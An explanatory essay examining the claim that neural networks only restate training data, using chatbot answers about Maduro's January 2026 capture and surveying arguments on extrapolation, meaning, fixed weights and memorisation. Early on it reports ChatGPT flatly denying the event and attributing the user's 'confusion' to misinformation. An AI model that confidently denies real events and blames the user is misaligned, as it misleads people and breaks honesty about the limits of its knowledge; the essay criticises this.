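# The claim that neural networks can only describe training data and cannot model current events

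## What the claim says, and four ways to read it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. The best-known networks today are language models, which learn from huge collections of text and run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A common criticism holds that a neural network is only a statistical summary of its training data, so it can restate the past but cannot model current events. People who make this criticism mean several different things by it, and at least one of them is plainly true.

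The capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, by American forces on 3 January 2026 has become a standard example. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, hours after the raid, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and taken him. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces the answers. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen", denied any invasion, and attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers, returned much the same denial and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

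### How a chatbot can miss the news

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of the machinery. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output on. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it:

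P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The company trains the model this way on trillions of words, trains it further to hold a conversation, and then releases it. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism analyzed the Maduro answers for the Columbia Journalism Review. Its analysis, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), gives September 2024 as the cutoff for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used, about fifteen months before the raid.

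A network's answer depends on its context as well as its weights. The context is the text or other input that the model receives when someone uses it, such as the question, the conversation so far, and any document the user pastes in. It changes what the network computes without changing the weights. Most chatbots now also have retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the results to the context. So a chatbot trained on data up to 2024 can still receive this morning's news if something triggers a search.

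### Two diagnoses of the Maduro answers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, blamed the technology itself. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, written on the day of the raid, he called pure language models "inevitably stuck in the past". He traced the error to the same source as their other fabrications, arguing that they correlate words and "lack stable, revisable world models". (A world model is an internal representation of a situation and how it changes, which the network uses to produce its output.) In his view, search and everything else are "glommed on top" and work more or less reliably. ChatGPT coped when he tried it himself a couple of hours after Wired did, and he took this to mean that OpenAI had already fixed the problem by hand.

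Wired had described the wrong answers as expected behaviour, but the Tow Center called them a product defect. When its researchers asked ChatGPT Wired's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. They reasoned that if the cutoff were the obstacle, the answers would be out of date every time, and that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days. They concluded that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so companies leave the decision to automatic routing systems, whose workings they do not disclose. A Perplexity spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that his company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

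The Tow Center probably has the better explanation of the immediate cause, although its own test is weaker than it looks. Two days is enough time for a company to fix an embarrassing answer, which is what Marcus suspected. Stronger evidence comes from the morning of the raid, when Wired also tried the free versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Both also run on language models with cutoffs, but by Marcus's own account they did not get the news wrong.

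Part of Marcus's charge still stands, because ChatGPT denied the news as well as lacking it. Someone back from fifteen months at sea who was asked "why did the United States capture Maduro?" would at least wonder what they had missed, since the question is itself evidence that something happened. ChatGPT's output presented fifteen-month-old information as current. People also ask chatbots questions with false premises, and a chatbot that accepted every premise would be worse. But ChatGPT didn't need to search to give the sensible answer, which was that its information stopped in September 2024 and it could not tell whether the capture had happened.

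### Four readings

Marcus's post is short, and it moves quickly from the cutoff, to unreliability "in the face of novelty", to the missing world models, and on to the conclusion that using language models to plot strategy in a war is "laughable". These claims need different evidence. The broader criticism, that networks can only describe their training data, comes apart in the same way into at least four readings:

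1. The weights contain nothing about events after the cutoff.
2. A network's outputs only recombine material from its training data.
3. A network cannot form a correct picture of a new situation, even when its input contains good evidence of it.
4. A network can predict correctly with no grasp of what causes what.

The claim about the weights is true almost by definition, because it restates what a cutoff is. The exceptions are that cutoffs are blurry at the edges and that a company can train the model further on newer text. The claim is also less damaging than it sounds. Someone who hasn't seen today's news has no memory of it either, and whether they can take it in once they see it is a separate question. The dispute is over the other three readings, and many bad arguments prove the claim about the weights and then assert one of the others as if it followed.

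**Recombination.** The crudest version of this reading is that neural networks copy their training data. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every input in a giant table of ready-made replies. Millière and Buckner reject the comparison as a literal account of language models. The models do memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they demonstrably produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

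A more careful sceptic therefore says that a network can interpolate, meaning it can handle cases that resemble its training examples closely enough, but will fail to extrapolate to cases where the training data offers little or no support. Some evidence supports this version. Superficial changes in the wording of a task can make a model's performance collapse, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge. But the sceptic hasn't defined "closely enough". Every new English sentence is made of old words, and most news involves familiar kinds of event. There have been many raids and deposed presidents before, so a model might get a good deal right about Venezuela by interpolation alone. Unless the sceptic specifies in advance what would count as going beyond the training data, no result can count against the claim.

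**New situations.** The claim that matters most for current events is that a network cannot form a correct picture of something new. If this is true, a model will still get the situation wrong when the evidence is in its context. ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January is only weak evidence against this, because a model can repeat a headline with very little processing.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) illustrates what stronger evidence would look like with an example of two systems. Both hold the same map of six places joined by passages and run the same route-finding procedure, so they answer every question about the map identically, including questions about routes that whoever drew it never considered. Each then receives reports on all fifteen possible connections in a different network of the same six places. One system records these as a new map, while the other keeps using the old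 one competently. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference.

For language models, this means that skill in a domain learned during training doesn't show whether the model can work out an unfamiliar one. Wu's point is about what a given piece of evidence supports; Wu does not say that networks resemble the system that stays stuck. Wu also distinguishes between acquiring something from a complete description and working it out from observations. ChatGPT's retrieval on 5 January was the first kind, since reporters had already written the description and ChatGPT only had to pass it on. Refuting the critic properly requires cases where nobody has yet written down the answer.

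**Causes.** A critic can grant that a network represents the present accurately, and even that it forecasts well, and still hold that it doesn't model why events happen. A barometer, for example, falls before a storm but contains no model of the weather. Good forecasts alone therefore can't settle whether the claim is true on this reading.

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) makes the worry more concrete with a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter. Somebody builds a computer out of dominoes that spring back up after falling, and arranges it to test whether a number is prime. With 641 dominoes in the input row, one particular domino, on the branch that signals a divisor, never falls. A system that tracked every domino could predict this perfectly. The domino stays up because 641 is prime, but the system could explain it only by the fact that the neighbouring domino never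 fell either, and so on back down the line.

The example works against the view that accurate tracking proves understanding. It is a weaker argument against neural networks themselves, since nothing prevents a network from representing both dominoes and primality, and Gupta and Pruthi say explicitly that they do not claim AI models are incapable of understanding. They do object to adding abstract concepts to the idea of a world model whenever it falls short, because the idea could then accommodate anything. A fair response is to test whether a system has the concept, since a system that understood the reason could predict what would happen with 642 dominoes without simulating any of them falling.

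### What understanding the present would involve

Gupta and Pruthi decline to define understanding at all, on the ground that a definition would give false precision. That is a reasonable policy for philosophers. But a claim that networks cannot do something needs some account of what doing it would look like. A workable definition goes by abilities: a system understands the present to the degree that it can

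- represent the current situation from evidence (given the morning's reports, its output reflects that Maduro is in American hands, and also that he is therefore not running a government from Caracas);
- revise that picture when the evidence changes, including whatever depended on the part that turned out to be wrong;
- answer what-if questions, such as what would probably have followed if the raid had failed;
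- give explanations that fit its predictions, so that if it forecasts unrest because of a power vacuum, and then learns that there is no vacuum, the forecast moves.

All four come in degrees, and a system may have some without the others. None requires the system to be conscious or the facts to be stored in its weights. The point about weights is open to challenge, because a chatbot that reads about the raid in one conversation and starts the next with unchanged weights has retained nothing. Wu lists retention and reuse as an achievement in its own right, and anyone who thinks that understanding the present requires remembering it later will find the definition too broad.

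Some recent work also supports defining understanding by abilities. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that look inside language models for something like beliefs are too fragile for that purpose, and that such work needs to be grounded in behaviour.

The main account from the other direction starts from models' internal mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding means having an internal feature that responds to the same thing under different descriptions. For example, researchers found a feature in one Claude model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. State-of-the-world understanding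 means connecting such features into facts. Principled understanding means having a general procedure that covers a class of cases, as when a small network trained on clock arithmetic learned a method instead of a memorised table.

Beckmann and Queloz divide the middle tier, the one that bears on the news, into static and dynamic understanding. Static understanding consists of factual links that training fixes in the weights, such as the link from the bridge to San Francisco. Dynamic understanding is a representation that the network updates while it runs. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a record of the current board inside the model that changed with each move. When they altered this record, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

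This distinction fits the Maduro episode closely. Beckmann and Queloz say that understanding is factive, meaning that the connections must hold in the actual world. So a model whose weights link Maduro to the presidency lost a little static understanding on 3 January 2026, though its weights had not changed. Only dynamic understanding could have made up for the loss. It corresponds roughly to the first two abilities in the working definition, representing and revising. What-if questions and explanations depend more on the principled tier.

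The two accounts differ on what counts as proof. The working definition judges a system by what it does, whatever goes on inside. Beckmann and Queloz doubt that this is enough, because they find language models to be a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with good ones running in parallel with memorised fragments and crude shortcuts. Broad success in behaviour cannot show which of these produced it. Even when a model has a good mechanism, the shortcuts sometimes override it. For example, models are less likely to accept a logically valid argument when its premises are implausible, even where researchers have found a circuit that handles the logic correctly. Beckmann and Queloz are also cautious about Othello, because it is a closed world of 64 squares with nothing hidden, and because the model seems to rely less on its record of the board and more on rules of thumb towards the end of a game. They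 also judge language models to be weak at discovering a new principle on the spot, but the contest report they cite for this covers 2024, and models have changed a great deal since.

It seems best to seek both kinds of evidence and to specify which ability each one tests. Altered problems and models trained only on old text test the recombination claim. Tasks with an invented rule show whether a model can learn something from its context, though usually something much smaller than a political crisis. Researchers who look inside networks can find a representation and watch it change, but mostly in small closed worlds. Networks that forecast the weather start from today's measurements, so they help show whether a network can use fresh evidence at all, but they give no explanations in words. The great advantage of forecasts of future events is that the answers cannot be in the training data,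 but these forecasts share the barometer's weakness. What-if questions and consistency checks test for that weakness directly. Audits of news answers, like Wired's on the morning of the raid, test the whole product, so a wrong answer may come from the network, the search results, or a router that never ran the search.

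## Arguments from principle, and the replies to them

Some critics hold that nobody needs to test a particular model, because its limits follow from how networks learn. Most of their arguments start from a true premise, and the error is usually in the step from that premise to a conclusion about current events.

### The present may differ from the past

The oldest argument is the problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Its machine-learning version goes like this:

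1. The usual statistical guarantees for a trained model assume that new cases come from the same source as the cases on which people tested it.
2. Today's events do not come from that source.
3. So nothing guarantees that the model will be right about today's events.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 fresh questions that somebody has drawn at random from a large pool. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate on the whole pool differs by more than ε from its error rate on the sample is at most

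2e^(−2Nε²)

where N is the number of questions. With N = 10,000 and ε set at two percentage points, that comes to less than one in a thousand. This is an excellent guarantee, but it covers that pool only. A model could get 95% of last year's questions right and 40% of this morning's without contradicting any theorem.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that neural networks have no guarantee of modeling current events correctly, not that they fail to do so. People have no such guarantee either. An editor who had covered Venezuela for thirty years also had to interpret the raid on Maduro using what she had learned from the past.

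Engineers call any difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. Whether a shift does harm depends on which regularities it breaks. "Maduro governs Venezuela" stopped being true on 3 January 2026, but it is still true that when several independent news agencies report the same raid, it probably took place. A network that relies on that second regularity can get the new situation right from reports in its context. To show that it can't, the critic needs a reason why new events should break regularities of that kind too.

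Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gave a reason in principle to doubt that the networks of his day could extrapolate. Unlike most sceptics about extrapolation, he defined in advance what would count as going beyond the training data. He describes each input as a list of features, each with a value, such as animate or inanimate. A new input lies inside the "training space" if each of its feature values appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise.

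In his main experiment, Marcus trained a small network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. It learned the task when he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, but when he trained it only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, it failed on odd ones. Given 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. Adults he asked informally about a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1.

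The failure follows from the training algorithm, which changes each connection's weight in proportion to the activity of the unit feeding it. The input unit for the last digit was always at zero, so the weights from it never changed. The algorithm also adjusts the weights into each output unit independently of the other outputs, so what the other nine output units learned about copying did not affect the tenth. Marcus grants that the network's answer was a reasonable induction, since every final digit in its data was 0, but it differs from the one people make.

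He got the same result with words. He trained a network to predict the next word on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". It did not produce "blicket". He argues that training it on 999 words would not help with the thousandth. If this held for today's models, they would handle news very badly, because news is full of new names.

But Marcus limited his proof to networks that learn each connection independently, and his examples give every word its own unit. Nearly all current language models use a different design, the transformer. These models break an unfamiliar word into tokens that did occur in training, so by Marcus's own definition "blicket" may well lie inside the training space. Transformers also have attention, which lets the computation at each position use information from earlier positions, with the same weights everywhere.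 Attention can fetch "blicket" from earlier in the sentence the same way it fetches "rose". Marcus had written that networks might overcome the limit if they had an operation for copying the contents of one variable into another, whatever those contents were. People still argue about whether attention amounts to such an operation, but completing the sentence about the blicket is no longer hard for language models.

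Another of Marcus's experiments remains more relevant. He first trained the copying network on all the numbers, odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. It failed to reverse the odd ones, although it could already copy them. It is reasonable to test whether any network can carry a skill over from one task to another, and experiments on in-context learning test this in modern networks.

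### Does a network only interpolate?

A more mathematical argument for the recombination claim draws on a theorem about kernel machines. A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that stores training examples, compares each new input with them by means of a similarity function (the kernel), and outputs a weighted sum of the results. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network's final output has a similar form. Gradient descent is the standard way to train networks: it repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. For an input x and training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, the formula is

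y(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where b is the output of the network before training. The similarity K is

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) dt

Here f is the network's output, and the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output at x would change if each weight moved slightly. The integral runs along the path the weights took during training. Two inputs therefore count as similar if the same weight changes affected both outputs in the same way.

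The critic can now argue that a trained network is a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples, that such a sum is reliable only near those examples, and that a network is therefore useless for events unlike them. Domingos partly agrees. He describes the weights as a superposition of the training examples, doubts that networks really discover new representations, and thinks his result helps explain why their performance can drop quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example.

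The proof is mostly bookkeeping. Each training step moves the weights by a sum of small changes, one for each example. The effect of each change on the output at x depends on the two gradients in the formula. Summing these effects over all of training shows that the final output is the initial output plus one total per example. Domingos then divides each total by K(x, xᵢ) and calls the result aᵢ, so that aᵢK(x, xᵢ) equals the total.

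Because of that division, the coefficients aᵢ depend on x, as Domingos notes in his first remark on the theorem. In an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed numbers, which ties its output to the stored examples. If the coefficients can vary with the input, the form alone excludes almost no functions. With a single training example x₁ for which K(x, x₁) is never zero, any function g can be written as a "weighted sum of similarities" by setting a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁) and b = 0.

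Even without this problem, inputs can be similar under the formula's measure, K, without resembling each other. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be close together by this measure however far apart they are as inputs. Inputs that share a rule can count as near neighbours even if they have nothing else in common. For a language model, x is the entire context, so if it includes this morning's reports, they enter every term of the sum.

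The theorem applies to every network trained in this way. If gradient descent led a network to the exact law behind its data, the formula would hold for that network too, so the formula can't show whether a network found the law or memorised the examples.

The conditions are also stricter than those of real training. The output must vary smoothly with the weights, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) must vary smoothly with the output, and the steps must be infinitely small. Domingos extends the result to training on random subsets of the data but leaves open whether it holds for other variants of gradient descent. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives a version for finite steps, which adds an error of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For a million steps of size 0.001, that sum is 1, which is not obviously negligible.

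Courtois and colleagues also find the dependence of the coefficients on x hard to interpret, and point out that the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment of training. Their experiments support the critic more than the theorem does. On simple tasks their networks interpolated perfectly and the kernel helped to explain the predictions. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on inputs too different from those in training. This is a real limitation of those networks on that task, and the researchers had to run the experiment to find it.

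"Only interpolates" has its own difficulty, which is that the standard definition makes the claim false. Interpolation in this sense means that a new point falls within the convex hull of the training data. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, point out how badly intuitions from the sheet of paper mislead here. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new one will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

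2^(d/2) / d

The result holds in the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, 100 dimensions would require about eleven trillion examples. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

They then checked real collections of images. Even with only 30 of the 512 features that a trained network computes from each picture, the share of test images inside the hull was 14% for a set of handwritten digits, 1% for the photographs of ImageNet and 0% for CIFAR, another photograph collection. With ten features, the share was at least 90% in all three, so the effect comes from the number of dimensions. Networks classify such images well, so in this sense they routinely extrapolate successfully. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), a method paper, had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when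 training and test data come from one source, since most of the volume lies near the boundary.

Test data lying outside the convex hull of the training data is weak evidence that a model can handle new situations. A photograph slightly brighter than every training photograph lies outside the hull, but nobody would call it a new situation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that all the test images in its experiments lie outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited", so an image's distance from the hull might be more informative than whether it lies outside.

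The definitions conflict even in simple cases. Marcus gives the example of a network trained on the vectors 101 and 011 and then tested on 111. Each digit has occurred in its place before, so 111 is inside his training space, and he would informally call this interpolation. But the convex hull of the two training vectors is the line segment between them, which doesn't contain 111, so by the convex-hull definition this is extrapolation. Anyone who claims that networks only interpolate therefore has to specify which definition they mean. For current events, the useful definition of extrapolation is probably handling a case that follows a rule the network should know (or can learn from its context) but lacks the surface features that accompanied the rule in training.

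### The octopus on the cable

Another argument is that even if a network produces good new sentences, it does not know what they are about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something outside language, the intent a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding is recovering i from e. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only on strings of text, so its training data contains expressions without the intents. They conclude that such a model cannot learn how expressions relate to intents, however much text it processes.

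In their famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar-sounding messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

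Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. It generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give adequate advice about bears, but this does not refute Bender and Koller, because their argument does not cover these chatbots. Companies now also train them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system might learn meaning from such additional data. They even concede that a text-trained model could learn something about what programs do from tests included in the code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, if its developers equipped it to recognise those tests.

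Their paper bears most directly on the news in its reply to an objection. It argues that people keep forming new intentions about their "constantly evolving inner and outer worlds", so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That follows only if memorising is the octopus's one alternative to meaning in their sense. A child who has learned long multiplication can work out infinitely many products without memorising them. If the structure of the messages reflects how ropes, sticks and bears behave, an octopus that is good enough at statistics might recover that structure and work out replies to messages it has never seen.

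In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi (2022) disputes the definition of meaning instead, arguing that meaning comes largely from the role a concept plays among other concepts and that reference to objects is often a separate matter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of words whose meaning can hardly come from pointing at things. Text is full of relations among concepts. Piantadosi adds that determining what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, and that looking at its architecture, training data or objective cannot settle the question.

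There is some evidence that text does carry this structure. A network represents a word or an image as an embedding, a long list of numbers. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that a linear transformation maps word embeddings from text-only models onto image embeddings from vision models closely enough to retrieve the right visual concept. The two kinds of model were trained separately, so the text must have contained information about how visible things resemble one another. But someone still has to find the transformation. A model could learn from text how things relate to one another without learning which things in the world its words refer to, and that link is roughly what Bender and Koller say is missing.

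*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is most forceful if only causal or informational links to the world can give a representation its content. The story is less persuasive to someone who thinks that a matching structure can also do this. Even if a causal link is required, the octopus may have one, because the bear caused A's message and the message reached the octopus through the cable.

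This last reply is strong for news. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been there, because they belong to a community that uses the name. According to the survey, Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that language models inherit reference in much the same way. Nearly everyone who knows about Maduro's capture learned of it from other people's reports. The important difference is that human readers have seen helicopters, soldiers and doors, and they use that experience to fill in what a report leaves out.

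The mildest form of the argument seems the most defensible today. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) argues that systems trained on text without its context learn provably impoverished representations of what speakers intend. Even on this argument, such systems can still learn something about intent, and the paper notes that the most capable models no longer train on text alone. Researchers have never agreed on whether a text-only model can understand language. In a 2022 poll that *Agentic Large Language Models* cites, about half of those working on language technology thought it could in some non-trivial sense.

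### Describing without explaining

In a March 2023 New York Times essay, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued that systems like ChatGPT lack the kind of intelligence that matters because they only extract patterns that support description and prediction. They hold that intelligence also requires causal explanation. Someone who sees an apple drop can describe what happened and predict that it will happen again when the hand opens. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and why, and so also establishes what could not happen.

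The premise about what the systems extract is weak. The task of predicting text doesn't determine how a network does it. A model that gives high probability to correct solutions of physics problems absent from its training data must get the physics from somewhere, and copying the wording of old solutions can supply only part of it. What-if questions can test whether the model has the explanation or a collection of useful shortcuts. Some theorems link robust behaviour under changed conditions to having a causal model.

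Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from data about the past, whereas people use causal theories to reason about the future. These theories lead people to run experiments, which create new data. A central idea of the paper is the "data-belief asymmetry", in which someone holds a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence and turns out to have been right to pursue it. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. A language model trained on the opinions of 1900 would presumably have advised the Wright brothers against attempting it.

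Felin and Holweg make a good point about inventors, but all evidence comes from the past, including the evidence people use to form theories, so being "backward-looking" doesn't by itself distinguish networks from people. Their real distinction is that people can intervene and see what happens. A network connected to a laboratory or a computer can do this too, but one that only answers questions cannot. The example of inventors also involves a selection effect, because people who tried to build perpetual motion machines had "data-belief asymmetries" too, meaning beliefs that went beyond the evidence. Such beliefs are mostly unhelpful to someone trying to judge what is happening in Caracas this morning.

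Richard Sutton's version deals more directly with current events. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the 2024 Turing Award. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argued that because they learn from records of what people did, they mimic beings that have a model of the world but don't have one themselves. He had made a similar case in Singapore that June. In *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), NUS News describes him showing a video of an infant crawling and examining toys to illustrate how people generate new knowledge through experience.

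What people say differs from what happens, but the two are related because text records outcomes. A model that predicts the next word of a football report is at some point predicting the score, and one that predicts a nurse's notes is predicting how the patient did. Still, the difference Sutton points out does create a bias. Plane crashes get far more coverage than safe landings, so a model that based its frequencies on the coverage would overestimate how often planes crash. Developers can partly correct this by training models on how real events turned out.

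Sutton's second complaint is that a language model will not be surprised. If something unexpected happens in a conversation, the model makes no adjustment. Patel objected that these models do predict the next token and update on the error in training, and that in use they can abandon a failing approach to a maths problem halfway through. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not what the world does in response. Sutton is right that the model's weights do not change during the conversation, but Patel is also right that its output can, so they seem to mean different things by "adjustment".

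### Fixed weights and a moving temperature

Behind Sutton's second complaint is a simple and popular argument:

1. The weights of a deployed network are fixed, and they come from past data.
2. A system with fixed parameters cannot follow a changing world.
3. So a deployed network cannot follow a changing world.

The second premise is false, and a thermometer is enough to show it. Engineers often pass noisy sensor readings through a filter, a procedure that keeps a running estimate of the true value. One of the simplest is

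new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reading − old estimate)

The number 0.5 is called the gain. An engineer chooses it from past experience of how noisy the sensor is and how fast the temperature moves, and then leaves it alone. Suppose the estimate starts at 20 degrees and the sensor reads 24, then 26, then 27:

| Reading | Old estimate | Difference | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 4 | 22 |
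| 26 | 22 | 4 | 24 |
| 27 | 24 | 3 | 25.5 |

The filter's gain is set entirely from past data, but its estimate changes with each new reading. In a language model, the weights correspond to the gain, the context to the readings, and the numbers the network computes as it runs to the estimate. Fixed weights therefore do not in themselves prevent a network from modeling current events. The filter example does not show whether a particular network's weights implement a good way of updating.

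It does show how a system of this kind goes wrong. Suppose the room now stays at exactly 27 degrees, but the sensor develops a fault and reads 30 every time. The estimate moves to 27.75, then 28.875, then about 29.4, and settles at 30. More data makes the estimate worse, and the filter can't detect the fault because the readings agree with one another and it has no variable for sensor error. A second thermometer would reveal the fault, but the filter couldn't use that information unless its designer added an estimate of the sensor's error and a rule for updating it.

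A gain that suited the past can also be wrong for the present. If the temperature rises steadily by one degree per reading, this filter ends up one degree behind, and if it rises by ten degrees per reading, the filter ends up ten degrees behind, however long it runs.

Both failures have counterparts in the news. A chatbot's weights encode roughly how much to trust different kinds of source. If a reliable outlet changed hands after the knowledge cutoff and began printing fabrications, a chatbot might move closer to the false story with every article it retrieved. A well-informed reader would catch this from other evidence, such as a report about the sale. A network could too, if it had learned during training some way to represent that a source has become unreliable.

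Patel made the best case against fixed weights when he summarized Sutton's position after the interview. He suggested that language models cannot learn on the job, however large they get, so they will need a new architecture that can. The filter has the same defect. After following the temperature all year, it is no better at doing so in December than it was in January, whereas a person who spent a year covering Venezuela would get better at covering it. Notes and longer contexts can make up for some of the difference, but nobody has shown from first principles how much.

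### Long chains of changes

The filter has one advantage over a transformer, which is that it handles readings one after another and carries its estimate forward, so it takes more steps when the history is longer. A transformer handles all the tokens in its input at once, in a fixed number of layers, so a longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers.

This matters for state tracking, which means keeping a representation of a situation correct as new information arrives. For example, five ministers might swap posts in a long series of reshuffles, and the task is to work out who ends up where. Each reshuffle is a permutation, one of the 120 ways of rearranging five things. The critic argues that following events requires combining many changes in order, that a network of fixed depth can perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last, and that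 it must therefore lose track when the sequence gets long enough.

With two ministers, there is a shortcut, which is to count the swaps in any order and check whether the total is odd or even. More complicated shortcuts of this general kind exist for three and four ministers, but not for five. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which contains the problems circuits can solve if their depth may grow slowly with the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later showed that transformers of fixed depth, with realistic limits on numerical precision, stay within a class called TC⁰, whose circuits have constant depth. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is the smaller class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can do the five-minister task at every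 length in a single pass.

The limit also concerns sequences of unbounded length, and may matter only for quite long ones. One can combine the reshuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand reshuffles take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. A model with dozens of layers might in principle track a long sequence, if training happened to produce this method.

Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit much further. Suppose the model writes the full list of posts after each reshuffle before going on to the next. Each list becomes part of its input, so the model only has to apply one change to the previous list to produce the next. The number of dependent steps then grows with the length of the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any machine that moves between a fixed set of states, given a number of written steps proportional to the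 length of the input. This result covers the five ministers and their 120 arrangements.

Marcus pointed out in 1998 that proofs about what networks can represent do not show what they can learn. The limit on a single pass does constrain learning, since training can't find weights that don't exist. The result about written steps shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Small errors also accumulate: a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting a thousand in a row right. This problem seldom arises in reading news, because a report on a reshuffle normally states who now has which job. But an AI agent that works from a long log of changes may have to work out the result itself.

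## Tests for copying: memorised text, altered problems and new results

The simplest version of the recombination claim, that a network copies its training data, is also the easiest to test, because researchers can look for matches between the network's output and that data.

### Memorised text

Researchers usually test for memorised text by giving a model the first part of passages from its training data and counting how often it produces the rest word for word. A match doesn't prove that the model memorised the passage, since some text is easy to guess. Most English speakers could finish "ladies and" without having seen the speech it came from.

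In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on text the model could have memorised and text it could not have. They used OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public. They gave it 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from the year after, and checked whether its continuation matched the original exactly.

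| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, set from the later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent copying at ten tokens was text the model could predict without having memorised it, but almost none was at 50 tokens. The one apparent false positive was a passage that had been in the training data. But even when given the opening, the model reproduced fewer than one in a hundred of the passages it had trained on.

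A model can, however, memorise much of a well-known book. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, and compared each with a newer book by the same author. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the newer book. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

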